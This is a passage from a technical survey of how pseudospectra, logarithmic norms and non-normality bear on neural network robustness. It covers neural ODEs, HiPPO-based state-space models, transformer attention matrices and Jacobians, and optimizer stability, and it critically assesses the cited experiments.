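from time 0 to time 1. An initial layer turns an image into the starting state x(0), and a final layer classifies x(1). Solving the equation in small time steps gives a residual network, a common design in which each layer adds a small update to its input.

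An attacker who alters the image moves the starting state slightly, and robustness depends on how far apart the original and altered states are at time 1. The logarithmic norm gives a bound on this distance. For a real matrix M, the logarithmic norm μ(M) is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2. It is the fastest rate at which the linear system dx/dt = Mx can initially stretch any vector, so unlike an ordinary norm it can be negative.

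The Jacobian of the neural ODE is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ. Let δ be the largest value of μ(DA) over all possible slopes of σ. Then the distance between any two solutions grows by a factor of at most e^δ between time 0 and time 1.

*Contractivity of Neural ODEs* (Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues, 2024) points out that bounding the eigenvalues of DA would not be enough, because the slopes change as the state moves. The slopes also changed this way in the alternating ReLU network.

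The pseudospectral abscissa α_ε(A) is the largest real part in the ε-pseudospectrum of A. *Pseudospectrum of horizonless compact objects* (2022), a physics paper, explains that the eigenvalues determine the abscissa's limit for small ε, and the logarithmic norm μ(A) determines its behavior for large ε. As ε grows, α_ε(A) − ε approaches μ(A).

No eigenvalue of a matrix has a real part above its logarithmic norm, and adding a matrix E of norm ε raises the logarithmic norm by at most ε. So α_ε(A) can't exceed μ(A) + ε. It comes close to this bound when ε is large. If v is a unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A, and E = εvvᵀ, then for large ε, A + E has an eigenvalue close to vᵀAv + ε, which equals μ(A) + ε.

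Subtracting the identity from the running example gives a stable continuous-time system. The new matrix A has rows (−0.5, 10) and (0, −0.5). Both eigenvalues are −0.5, the distance to instability is still 0.0249, and the logarithmic norm is 4.5. The difference α_ε(A) − ε is 1.82 at ε = 1, 3.64 at ε = 10 and 4.38 at ε = 100, so it approaches 4.5 only when ε is much larger than the norm of A. A plot at ε = 0.01, which one might draw to study small weight errors, gives little idea of the logarithmic norm.

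The logarithmic norm can also overestimate growth. For this A, it gives an upper bound of e^4.5, or about 90, on the growth factor at time 1, while the largest actual growth is about 6.1. A disturbance would reach the bound only if it kept growing at the fastest initial rate, but here it soon turns away from the direction that grows fastest.

### Finding the smallest stabilizing change

De Marinis and colleagues start from a trained network and choose a target δ below its current value. They then look for the smallest change to A, measured in the Frobenius norm, that brings the logarithmic norm of DA down to δ for the worst possible slopes. The method has two levels:

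1. Fix the size ε of the change and write the new matrix as A + εE, where E has Frobenius norm 1.
2. Find the slopes D that make the logarithmic norm of D(A + εE) largest. The worst slopes are usually all at one end or the other of the allowed range.
3. Add up the squared amounts by which the eigenvalues of the symmetric part exceed δ, and move E in the direction that reduces this sum fastest. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sum stops falling. This is the inner level.
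4. If the sum is still above zero, increase ε with a version of Newton's method and return to step 2. This is the outer level, and it stops at the smallest ε found for which the sum is practically zero.

The problem is not convex, so the method may find a local minimum rather than the smallest change of all.

For the 2 × 2 matrix A with all slopes equal to 1, we can calculate by hand that subtracting 1.75 from every entry lowers the logarithmic norm from 4.5 to 1. This change has Frobenius norm 3.5. Subtracting 3.5 times the identity lowers the logarithmic norm by the same amount, but that change has Frobenius norm 4.95. The smaller change also raises the distance to instability from 0.025 to about 1.7. Lowering the logarithmic norm can therefore also protect against changes to the weights, although the experiments tested only changes to the input.

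After computing the new matrix, De Marinis and colleagues froze it and retrained the rest of the network. They tested the retrained networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The attack shifted every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increased the network's error. The table gives the accuracy under one attack size for each dataset, for 64 × 64 matrices A. "Identity shift" is an older method that subtracts a multiple of the identity from A, and "diagonal change" is the new method restricted to the diagonal entries.

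| Dataset | Attack size | Standard training | Identity shift | Smallest change | Smallest diagonal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.08 | 28.7% | 66.9% | 74.1% | 68.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.04 | 28.5% | 58.9% | 57.3% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 43.9% | 52.9% | 55.6% | 55.9% |
| SVHN | 0.008 | 45.6% | 63.4% | 65.9% | 66.5% |

With the method, accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 97.7% on MNIST and rose from 74.6% to 76.2% on CIFAR-10. However, the researchers chose δ separately for each attack size, so the best accuracy on unaltered images and the best accuracy under attack generally come from different networks. A user has to pick one network without knowing how strong the attack will be.

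The gain over standard training is large, but the logarithmic norm may not account for all of it, since the stabilized networks also had the norm of their last layer fixed at 1. These accuracies also probably overstate robustness, because the attack takes a single step, and attacks that take many small steps usually reduce accuracy more.

The identity shift helped a great deal, but on MNIST the smallest full change did better at every attack size and kept 97.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 91.0% for the shift. Someone choosing between them from a plot of the pseudospectrum would favor the shift, because subtracting c times the identity moves the whole pseudospectrum left by c at every ε. However, the shift damps every direction equally, including those the network needs, and a pseudospectrum doesn't show which directions those are.

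### The HiPPO matrix

State-space models offer a better test, because their recurrent part is linear and the theory applies to it exactly. Each one follows

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx + Du

where u is the input, y is the output and x is a state of n numbers. A practical model stacks many of these systems in layers with nonlinear functions in between.

The initial A matters a great deal. A popular choice is the HiPPO matrix, which makes the state a running summary of all past input. The state's n numbers are the coefficients of the best approximation of the input's history by Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials of increasing degree. The HiPPO matrix has −j in the jth diagonal position, −√((2j − 1)(2k − 1)) in row j and column k below the diagonal, and zeros above it. Its eigenvalues are therefore its diagonal entries, −1, −2, …, −n.

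If A is diagonal, each step takes about n multiplications instead of n². Changing coordinates from A to V⁻¹AV, where the columns of V are the eigenvectors of A, makes it diagonal, but Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2023) stress in *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization* that the condition number of V grows exponentially with n. Their formula for the resolvent implies that when n is only 10, a tiny change to the matrix can move the eigenvalue −7 by more than 260,000 times the size of the change. For larger n, rounding errors make the computed eigenvectors useless.

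The HiPPO matrix looks very fragile judged by its eigenvector condition number, but robust judged by its logarithmic norm. The symmetric part of the matrix is −½(I + bbᵀ), where b is the vector with entries √(2j − 1). Its largest eigenvalue, which is the logarithmic norm, is −½ for any n above 1. Every disturbance of the state therefore shrinks from the start, with no transient growth.

The distance to instability is also large. *Unstable modes in projection-based reduced-order models*, a 2018 paper on simplified simulations, quotes the standard result that the ε-pseudospectrum of a matrix A extends at most ε beyond its numerical range, the set of all values v*Av for unit vectors v. For the HiPPO matrix, every value in this set has real part at most −½, so the distance to instability is at least 0.5, however large n is. For n = 10, the Bauer–Fike lower bound on this distance is less than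 0.000004. Small changes to the HiPPO matrix can move its eigenvalues a long way, but they stay in the stable region.

### A normal matrix that is less robust

The HiPPO matrix is the sum of a normal matrix, whose eigenvalues all have real part −½, and the rank-one matrix −½bbᵀ. The diagonal models S4D and S5 avoid the bad eigenvectors by dropping the rank-one part and diagonalizing the normal matrix, which is easy because its eigenvectors are perpendicular. An older model, S4, keeps both parts.

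The distance to instability is exactly 0.5 for the normal matrix and between 0.5 and about 0.73 for the HiPPO matrix, so this measure hardly distinguishes them. But Yu and colleagues prove that for every n, the outputs of the two systems differ substantially on some inputs, although they converge as n grows for any fixed, sufficiently smooth input. The response of the diagonal system has sharp spikes at particular frequencies, and the last spike stays the same height as n grows.

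For n = 32, the last spike is at a frequency of about 322.5. If the output is the first number in the state, their formulas give an amplitude of about 0.45 for the diagonal system at that frequency, compared with 0.0022 for HiPPO. The term that S4D drops explains this 200-fold difference. It damps disturbances along b, the direction of the input vector B, at a rate of n²/2, or 512 here.

The resolvent norm can't show this, because it measures the response to the worst possible direction and is at most 2 on the imaginary axis for both matrices. The analysis has to include B and C, as with any question about inputs and outputs.

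### Perturb, then diagonalize

Yu and colleagues propose keeping the rank-one part and adding a small matrix E to the whole HiPPO matrix before diagonalizing it. This works because a non-normal matrix with ill-conditioned eigenvectors is close to matrices with much better-conditioned ones. For any n × n matrix A and any ε between 0 and 1, some change of norm at most ε reduces the eigenvector condition number to at most 4n^(3/2)(1 + ‖A‖/ε), which grows only polynomially with n. The new eigenvalues may be far from the old ones, but that doesn't matter as long as the system's response to its input stays nearly the same.

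Gradient descent finds E by minimizing the condition number plus γ times the norm of E, where γ sets the trade-off between the two. For n = 64, an E of norm 38.9 gave a condition number of 15, and an E of norm 0.27 gave 1,220. The models initialized this way are called S4-PTD and S5-PTD, short for "perturb-then-diagonalize".

In a synthetic test, models had to recover the amplitude of a sine wave after training on frequencies up to 80. S4D failed just above that range, near a spike at about 83, where its prediction fell below −4 as the true amplitude rose from 0 to 1. S4-PTD extrapolated much better.

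The more realistic test used CIFAR-10 images, each presented as a sequence of pixels. Yu and colleagues trained S4D and S4-PTD on clean images, then added 10% sinusoidal noise at frequencies near S4D's spikes. Both models were accurate on clean images, but only S4-PTD performed well on the noisy ones. The researchers chose this noise to make S4D fail, and they note that S4D's sensitive frequencies become sparser as n grows, so typical noise should do less harm.

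On clean data, the method makes less difference. Long-Range Arena is a set of six classification tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 items. S5-PTD averaged 87.6% accuracy on these tasks, compared with 87.5% for S5. S4-PTD averaged 86.6%, compared with 84.9% for S4D and 86.1% for S4.

S4D was less robust than S4-PTD even though its state matrix is normal, so normality doesn't protect a network against changes to its input. This comparison doesn't show that non-normality does, because S4-PTD also ends up with a diagonal, and therefore normal, matrix. Its change of coordinates moves the useful structure of the HiPPO matrix into the input vector, V⁻¹B. The pseudospectrum of either stored matrix is a set of discs and can't reveal this structure.

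The theory behind S4-PTD doesn't fully explain its robustness. Yu and colleagues prove that a small perturbation E changes the system's response by at most about (2 ln n + 4)‖E‖, if B and C have length 1. In the CIFAR-10 test, E was about a tenth as large as the HiPPO matrix, which has a norm of about 650 for n = 32. E therefore had a norm of around 65, roughly a hundred times the distance to instability. The bound on the error is then about 700, while the original response is at most 2. The experiment is the evidence that the method works with an E of that size, and it works because of how gradient descent chose E.

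### State-space models since 2025

Later work has moved away from copying HiPPO exactly. Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, place the eigenvalues of the discrete-time matrix evenly around a circle just inside the unit circle, so the model covers all frequencies equally. Their model, S4D-DFouT, reached 87.9% accuracy on a version of the hardest Long-Range Arena task with sequences of 65,536 items. They report that it is the first model to learn this task without a separate pretraining stage.

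They also tested what happens when the input changes. Models learned to recognize 35 spoken words from audio sampled 16,000 times a second, then had to classify audio with only half as many samples:

| Model | Initial state matrix | Accuracy at 16 kHz | Accuracy at 8 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | HiPPO | 96.1% | 91.3% |
| S4D | HiPPO without the rank-one part | 95.8% | 91.1% |
| S5 | HiPPO without the rank-one part | 96.5% | 94.5% |
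| S4D-DFouT | Evenly spaced eigenvalues | 96.1% | 93.9% |

S4 and S4D both lost about 4.8 points, although S4 starts with a non-normal matrix and S4D with a normal one. S5 starts with the same kind of matrix as S4D but lost only 2 points. The evenly spaced eigenvalues of S4D-DFouT seem to help, but spacing doesn't affect a diagonal matrix's distance to instability, which depends only on how close the eigenvalues are to the unit circle.

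Solozabal and colleagues also cast doubt on Long-Range Arena as a test of long memory. On a similar task with CIFAR-10 images, a model kept its accuracy when they limited its memory to the last 32 pixels, or one row of the image. High scores on such tasks therefore may not require the long memory that HiPPO was designed to provide.

Lienen, Saydemir and Günnemann (2025) address a different problem, random noise, in *UnHiPPO*. They observe that HiPPO treats every input value as exact, so its summary of the past includes the noise. They rederive the matrix on the assumption that the inputs are noisy measurements of a hidden signal, using a Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating such a signal. This changes the initial matrix and input vector but adds no computation when the model runs.

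In speech recognition with added Gaussian noise, the new starting point improved accuracy when the noise level in testing differed from that in training. When the two levels were the same, it improved accuracy at high noise and reduced it slightly at low noise. A stability measure wouldn't have revealed this remedy, because HiPPO's logarithmic norm is negative and noise therefore can't grow in its state. The noise harms the model just by being stored there.

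By 2026, this work had extended to deliberate attacks, such as those for which Anand and Pappas derived their error bounds.

### Pseudospectral measures and measured losses

The obvious next experiment is to compute the distance to instability or the Kreiss constant for many trained networks and check whether it predicts how much accuracy each network loses when noise is added to its weights. A brief search of arXiv found no such study, though it could easily have missed one that uses different terms.

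In the closest test, Yu and colleagues varied the size of E and recorded both the eigenvector condition number and the accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 sequences. The condition number fell steadily as E grew. Accuracy was best when E was between 1% and 100% of the size of the HiPPO matrix, and it dropped on either side. A lower condition number therefore went with better accuracy only until E overwhelmed the HiPPO matrix. The test compared starting points on clean data, so it doesn't show whether the condition number of a trained matrix predicts a loss of accuracy under noise.

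## Measurements on trained transformers and on the training process

In 2026, several researchers applied this theory to transformers and to training. They mostly analyzed attention matrices, Jacobians and the matrices that describe one training step, rather than stored weight matrices.

In a transformer, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector, and attention heads move information between tokens. A head scores how relevant token j is to token i by computing x_iᵀW_qᵀW_k x_j, where x_i and x_j are their vectors and W_q and W_k are weight matrices. In GPT-2 small, these matrices are 64 × 768, and because they aren't square, they have no eigenvalues. Their individual entries also mean little because, as Li (2026) points out in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, multiplying W_q by any invertible matrix G and W_k by the inverse transpose of G leaves every score unchanged. Rescaling ReLU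 units caused a similar problem in recurrent networks, but attention heads allow a much wider range of changes to the weights.

An attention matrix, a layer's Jacobian and a training step each turn a state into another state of the same size, so multiplying them over depth or time makes sense. This often makes them better to analyze than weight matrices. But a small change to an attention matrix is not a small change to a weight, so the results concern transient growth more than weight robustness.

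### What the causal mask fixes

In the companion paper, Li analyzed the attention matrices of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B on texts of 128 tokens. The entry in row i and column j is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, so every row sums to 1. A causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so each attention matrix A is lower triangular, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is always (1, 0, …, 0).

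The mask alone makes these matrices strongly non-normal. As long as no other token attends only to itself, the powers of A approach the matrix P, which has ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere. P copies the first token's value to every position, so it turns the vector (1, 0, …, 0), of length 1, into a vector of n ones, of length √n.

This forces the Kreiss constant to be at least √n. Near z = 1, the resolvent is approximately P/(z − 1), and multiplying its norm by |z| − 1 leaves the norm of P, which is √n. For 128 tokens that is 11.314. Li found this value in every attention matrix, trained or random, so the raw Kreiss constant measures the length of the text, not what the model learned. The proof gives only the lower bound, and the equality is an empirical observation.

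Li solves this by subtracting P from A. Because AP = PA = P² = P, the powers of the new matrix are (A − P)ᵏ = Aᵏ − P. For example, a three-token attention matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes the matrix with rows (0, 0, 0), (−0.1, 0.1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The new matrix sends any vector with equal entries to zero, so its output depends only on the differences between entries. The Kreiss constant of A − P can vary from head to head.

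### Trained heads and shuffled heads

After this subtraction, the mask still contributes some non-normality. Li therefore compared each attention matrix with a copy in which the values in each row were randomly shuffled among the positions the mask allows. Shuffling preserves how concentrated each row is but destroys any pattern in where the attention goes.

| Model | Heads | Significantly less non-normal than shuffled | Significantly more | Median ratio of Kreiss constants, real to shuffled |
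|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 125 | 12 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-410m | 384 | 330 | 38 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 1,021 | 2 | 0.22 |

Training therefore made most heads less prone to transient growth than their shuffled copies. In Pythia-410m, the typical head matched its shuffled copies at checkpoints up to about 1.1 billion training tokens, and the difference appeared later.

Li attributes the reduction to attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token, and describes them as dampers. Part of the damping can be derived directly. If a token puts a share s of its attention on the first token, its row in A − P contains −(1 − s) and positive entries that sum to 1 − s, so the squares in that row add up to at most 2(1 − s)². With 128 rows, the spectral norm of A − P is at most 16(1 − s), where s is now the smallest share in any row after the first. If every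 token puts at least 15/16 of its attention on the first token, the norm is at most 1 and the Kreiss constant is exactly 1. Shuffling moves the large entries to other columns and breaks this pattern. The comparison shows that the sinks are learned, but the damping is a mathematical consequence of a strong sink.

The heads that stood out in the other direction were mostly previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before. Such a head's matrix resembles the chains used for memory in recurrent networks. Apart from the forced eigenvalue of 1, its eigenvalues are close to zero, but its pseudospectrum forms a ring near the unit circle. GPT-2's clearest previous-token head had a median Kreiss constant of 9.63 after the subtraction, but its shuffled copies had 9.12, so the high value is little evidence of a learned property.

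In two other GPT-2 heads, differences between positions grew about 16-fold, peaking after the matrix was applied 19 times in one head and 64 times in the other. No shuffled copy showed this growth. But GPT-2 small has 12 layers and applies each head once, so this growth never happens in the model.

The Kreiss constant of a head also depends on the input. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On ordinary text, GPT-2's induction heads mostly act as sinks, with constants between 1.0 and 1.6. When Li gave the model a random sequence and then the same sequence again, the constants rose to between 2.0 and 2.8, so a plot for one input doesn't show how such a head behaves on others.

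### Eigenvalues and survival over depth

To study a whole model, Li averaged the attention matrices of all heads in each layer, subtracted P and multiplied the results across layers. The norm of this product is the largest share of a difference between positions that can survive to the last layer. Li compared this norm with the product of the layers' spectral radii, which is the prediction from eigenvalues.

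| Model | Layers | Measured survival | Eigenvalue prediction | Measured ÷ predicted | Same ratio, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 4.8 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 9.7 × 10⁻²² | 7.5 × 10⁻³³ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the trained models, the eigenvalue prediction is too small by seven to eleven orders of magnitude. Li writes in the abstract that this error is absent in the shuffled matrices, but that is roughly true only for GPT-2. In the deeper models, the prediction for shuffled matrices is too large by about three and seven orders of magnitude. Training changes the error greatly, but eigenvalues also predict the shuffled products poorly. This isn't surprising, since the matrices differ from layer to layer, like the changing Jacobians of a recurrent network.

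Part of the error also comes from leaving out most of the transformer, including the skip connections that add each layer's input to its output. When Li averaged each attention matrix with the identity to imitate these connections, a share of 0.41 survived GPT-2's 12 layers, about 300 times the eigenvalue prediction. That error is still large, but much smaller than the 29-million-fold error without them. Both calculations leave out the feedforward layers and the matrices that transform information as it moves between tokens.

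### A contest between two sets of measures

Li also compared how well two sets of measures predict properties of attention heads, and fixed the main rules in advance. The first set consisted of eigenvalue quantities and simpler statistics, including matrix norms, the share of attention on the first token and how evenly each row spreads its attention. The second consisted of the Kreiss constant, pseudospectral radii, the Henrici departure and related measures of non-normality. Li tested the regressions on heads that were not used to fit them. The second set passed if, on its own, it predicted better than the first, or if adding it to the first improved the prediction. Li later required the result to hold under two ways of preparing the data, after noticing that the choice affected some outcomes.

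| Property to predict | GPT-2 | Pythia | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a difference persists at half the model's depth | Helped | Helped | Helped |
| Size of the largest transient | Helped | No | Helped |
| Growth beyond the first step | No | Helped | No |
| Whether a head is a previous-token head | Helped | No | Helped |
| Whether a head is an induction head | No | No | No |
| How much removing the head harms the model | No | No | No |

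Pseudospectral measures predicted persistence over depth more reliably than they predicted anything else. On Llama, these measures alone explained 45% or 46% of the variance, depending on how Li prepared the data, compared with 42% or 31% for the rival set. The rival set was strong, so this is a real gain. However, persistence is itself a property of the attention matrix, so predicting it from another description of that matrix is much less surprising than predicting what a network does.

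The last row of the table is the closest to a robustness test, because it concerns damage to the model's predictions. In all three models, every measure of either kind explained almost none of the variance in this damage. Li suggests that a head's importance depends on how it connects to other heads, which no summary of a single matrix can show.

Li also planned to test whether these measures predict sensitivity to changed or adversarial inputs, but did not run the test. The connection Sengupta and Friston made between pseudospectra and adversarial attacks therefore remains untested in these models, even though the models' attention matrices are probably the most thoroughly analyzed of any network's.

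### Jacobians of three language models

A transformer layer's Jacobian includes its feedforward part and skip connection as well as attention. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, and averaged them over 1,000 text samples. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads and adds to, with 4,096 numbers in Llama and OLMo. Fernando and Guitchounts measured non-normality but didn't compute pseudospectra.

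In Llama, the Henrici departure fell from 0.91 in early layers to 0.47 in late ones, mostly because the skip connection makes up more of the Jacobian in late layers. Each Jacobian is J = I + R, where I comes from the skip connection and R from what the layer adds to the stream. Subtracting the identity changes only the eigenvalues in the Schur factorization and leaves the non-normal part as it was. The departure of R is therefore the departure of J divided by the ratio of their Frobenius norms, ‖R‖/‖J‖. Fernando and Guitchounts report that this ratio fell from 0.963 to 0.518. If these figures come from the same layers as the departures, the departure of R barely changes, from about 0.94 early to 0.91 late, so the late layers' own computation is still strongly non-normal.

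Fernando and Guitchounts analyzed OLMo before and after training. Before training, the Jacobians beyond the first layer were almost symmetric, with eigenvalues clustered near 1. Training made the Jacobians of the early and middle layers much less symmetric, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern. But an untrained layer adds so little to the stream that J is close to the identity and would look normal whatever the structure of R. Training could have changed the Jacobians by making R larger, by changing its structure, or both.

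Their most informative experiment varied the non-normality of each layer's Jacobian while keeping its eigenvalues fixed. In the Jacobian's Schur factorization, Q(Λ + N)Q*, Λ contains the eigenvalues and N is the non-normal part above the diagonal. They multiplied N by values from 0 to 2, including 1, in every layer and then multiplied the modified Jacobians together. They measured the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of directions in which a disturbance can reach the end of the model. The effective rank equals m when m singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

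| Model | N removed | N as trained | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Non-normality therefore narrows the path through the network about sixfold at fixed eigenvalues. The structure of N matters as well as its size. Replacing N in Llama with random matrices of the same Frobenius norm raised the effective rank from about 7 to about 216. In untrained OLMo, changing N had almost no effect.

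Fernando and Guitchounts write that removing N "largely dissolves the bottleneck", which seems too strong for Llama. The effective rank after removing N is 45, still only about 1% of the 4,096 dimensions, so eigenvalues and other features of the matrices account for much of the narrowing.

The experiment also altered only a linear model of the network. The researchers computed each Jacobian for a single token, which left out attention between tokens. A product of averaged Jacobians can behave differently from the Jacobians along any real text. The researchers never ran a language model with its non-normal part removed, so we don't know how its output would change.

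A low effective rank suggests that a deliberately chosen disturbance could do far more harm than a random one. Raghavan and colleagues found this difference for weight changes in image classifiers, but someone would have to test for it in the actual models.

### Gradient descent with and without momentum

Training also applies a map repeatedly, in this case to the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights θ by −η times the gradient of the loss, where η is the learning rate. Near a minimum, each step multiplies a small deviation by I − ηH, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. H is symmetric, so I − ηH is normal and its eigenvalues alone determine how much a deviation can grow. Training is unstable if the largest eigenvalue of H, called the sharpness, exceeds 2/η.

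In practice, training continues past this limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and stays there, while the loss fluctuates in the short run but falls over time. A linear analysis correctly predicts when oscillations begin, but not that the network keeps learning.

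Most optimizers are more complicated. Momentum keeps a running sum v of past gradients, multiplied by a number β at each step, and moves the weights by −ηv. The state then consists of both θ and v, and the matrix for one step is

| | Effect of θ | Effect of v |
|---|---|---|
| New θ | I − ηH | −ηβI |
| New v | H | βI |

This matrix is generally non-normal. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (Ghosh, 2026) studied whether the matrix's eigenvector condition number κ(V) could warn of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. Ghosh trained a 241-parameter network on a synthetic regression task for 600 steps, with β = 0.9 and η = 0.18.

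The loss spiked nine times between steps 15 and 95, and then training stabilized. κ(V) was mostly between 50 and 500 during the unstable phase and between 10 and 30 afterwards. The spectral radius stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout, so it didn't distinguish the two phases. This appears to be the kind of case for which people recommend looking beyond eigenvalues.

The sharpness gave an earlier warning, however, crossing Ghosh's threshold of 11.1 at about step 10, 23 steps before the first spike in the lead-time analysis. κ(V) gave no warning before the first two of those spikes and 10 to 45 steps of warning before later ones. The comparison slightly favors the sharpness, because its threshold was too low. It was set at 2/η, the limit for plain gradient descent, but Cohen and colleagues show that the limit with this kind of momentum is (2 + 2β)/η, or 21.1. A lower threshold is crossed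 earlier, and here one early crossing counted as the warning for every later spike.

### The condition number as a function of sharpness

κ(V) and sharpness are also less independent than they seem. Since H is symmetric, we can rotate the coordinates to its eigenvectors, which splits the large matrix into separate 2 × 2 matrices. Each eigenvalue λ of H gives one with rows (1 − ηλ, −ηβ) and (λ, β). With eigenvectors of length 1, κ(V) for the whole matrix is the largest condition number among these small matrices. For momentum, then, κ(V) depends only on η, β and the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

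At Ghosh's settings, the condition number κ(V) is about 11 for an eigenvalue of 10, 48 for 20, and 165 for 21. It becomes infinite at 21.10, just below the stability limit of 21.11. A sharpness that stays near this limit would therefore be expected to produce the high values in the unstable phase. κ(V) also becomes infinite for an eigenvalue near 0.015, which could explain some isolated peaks late in training, when nothing was wrong.

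The spectral radius failed because any zero or negative Hessian eigenvalue gives the update matrix an eigenvalue of at least 1. The Hessians of neural networks nearly always have such eigenvalues, so the spectral radius is at least 1 even when training is going well. Checking only the sharpest direction would have been more useful than abandoning eigenvalues.

The scale used to record momentum also matters, as scaling did for ReLU units. For λ = 5, Ghosh illustrates transient growth in a stable system with a 2 × 2 matrix whose rows are (0.1, −0.162) and (5, 0.9). Its spectral radius is 0.949 and its norm is 5.1. If we record ηv instead of v, the rows become (0.1, −0.9) and (0.9, 0.9), the norm falls to 1.43, and the condition number falls from 6.2 to 1.6. Ghosh gives the original condition number as 34, but that figure is close to the number of steps for which the bound on growth stays above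 1. The weights follow exactly the same path in both cases, so most of the fivefold growth comes from recording momentum as v rather than ηv.

### What an upper bound permits

The theorem behind Ghosh's warning signal starts from a correct inequality, ‖Jᵗ‖ ≤ κ(V)ρ(J)ᵗ, where J is the update matrix and ρ(J) is its spectral radius. If the right-hand side is at most 1, no disturbance can be larger after t steps than at the start. The theorem states that growth is possible "if and only if" the right-hand side exceeds 1 for some t, but the inequality proves only the "only if" direction. The right-hand side is an upper bound, so it can exceed 1 even when no disturbance grows.

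The matrix with rows (0.5, 0.1) and (0, 0.501) is a counterexample. Its eigenvector condition number is about 200, so the bound exceeds 1 for the first seven steps. But its norm is about 0.55, so it shrinks every vector at every step. Ghosh's formula is meant to give the earliest step at which the bound permits growth, but for this matrix it gives step 8, the first step at which the bound rules growth out.

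The wider experiments gave mixed results. With β = 0.95, κ(V) again separated the phases, but the spectral radius also reacted, reaching 1.28. A repeat with five random seeds began with gentle training and produced no sharp loss spikes, so it couldn't test the warning signal. In those runs, κ(V) was between 30 and 100, which overlaps with its range in the original run's unstable phase. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, the spectral radius grew to about 33 while the loss converged normally, and κ(V) showed no consistent pattern. Ghosh attributes this to an approximation that treats Adam's adjustments as fixed.

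*Transient Amplification in Cascaded Gradient Methods* (Ariq and Wiest, 2026) proves a sound theorem about transient growth in optimizers. The theorem covers methods in which one set of variables, the leader, influences another, the follower, but not the reverse. Suppose that each set on its own shrinks to at most γ times its size at each step, that both update matrices are symmetric, and that the influence has norm at most c. Then the growth after t steps is at most the norm of the matrix with rows (γᵗ, 0) and (ctγᵗ⁻¹, γᵗ), and a 2 × 2 example reaches this bound.

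For γ = 0.5 and c = 10, that example is the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (10, 0.5). The norms of its powers peak at 10.02, while those of 0.5 times the identity never exceed 1. Both matrices have the same eigenvalues, so any rule based only on eigenvalues predicts the same peak for both and is wrong by at least 4.5 for one of them.

The worst case can be rare. When Ariq and Wiest kept the eigenvalues and the strength of the influence fixed but changed its direction, the peak fell from 73.8 to 1. For random directions in 200 dimensions, the median peak was 1.04.

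Eigenvalues can predict where the sharpness settles during training even when the optimizer has momentum or other forms of memory, which generally make its update non-normal. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to about 1. At high learning rates, the sharpness settled near the value at which an eigenvalue of the optimizer's update leaves the unit circle.

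### Predicting failed training runs

*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares several predictors of training failure. It fits a linear map to the inputs and outputs of each transformer layer before training, then scores each predictor by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

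| Measure before training | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of eigenvalues with absolute value between 0.90 and 1.05 | 0.995 |
| Spectral radius | 0.845 |
| Eigenvector condition number | 0.687 |

This ranking is the opposite of what Ghosh's experiment suggests. But 81 of the 84 networks without normalization layers, which control the size of activations, failed, while none of the 130 networks with them did. Predicting failure only from whether a network has these layers would score 0.989. The eigenvalues may therefore score 0.995 only because they reveal which networks lack normalization layers, and the condition number may score low only because it doesn't.

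Kim and colleagues then added a training penalty that discouraged eigenvalues from leaving the unit circle or crowding too closely around it. In networks without normalization layers, trained at high learning rates, the penalty reduced failures from 16 of 24 runs to 3. General-purpose penalties that required similar amounts of computation left 11 to 13 failures. This is better evidence than the prediction scores that these eigenvalues are involved in failure, although the penalty may also change other properties of the network.

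### Choosing a baseline

The right baseline depends on the claim. Shuffled attention is a good baseline for claims about learned patterns, because the mask makes every attention matrix non-normal. Comparing with an untrained network can show that a property comes from training, but not which change in the weights produced it. The best test of whether non-normality matters beyond the eigenvalues keeps the eigenvalues fixed, as Fernando and Guitchounts did. Ghosh compared two phases of the same run, a comparison that can't separate the effect of κ(V) from that of anything else that changed between them, including the sharpness.

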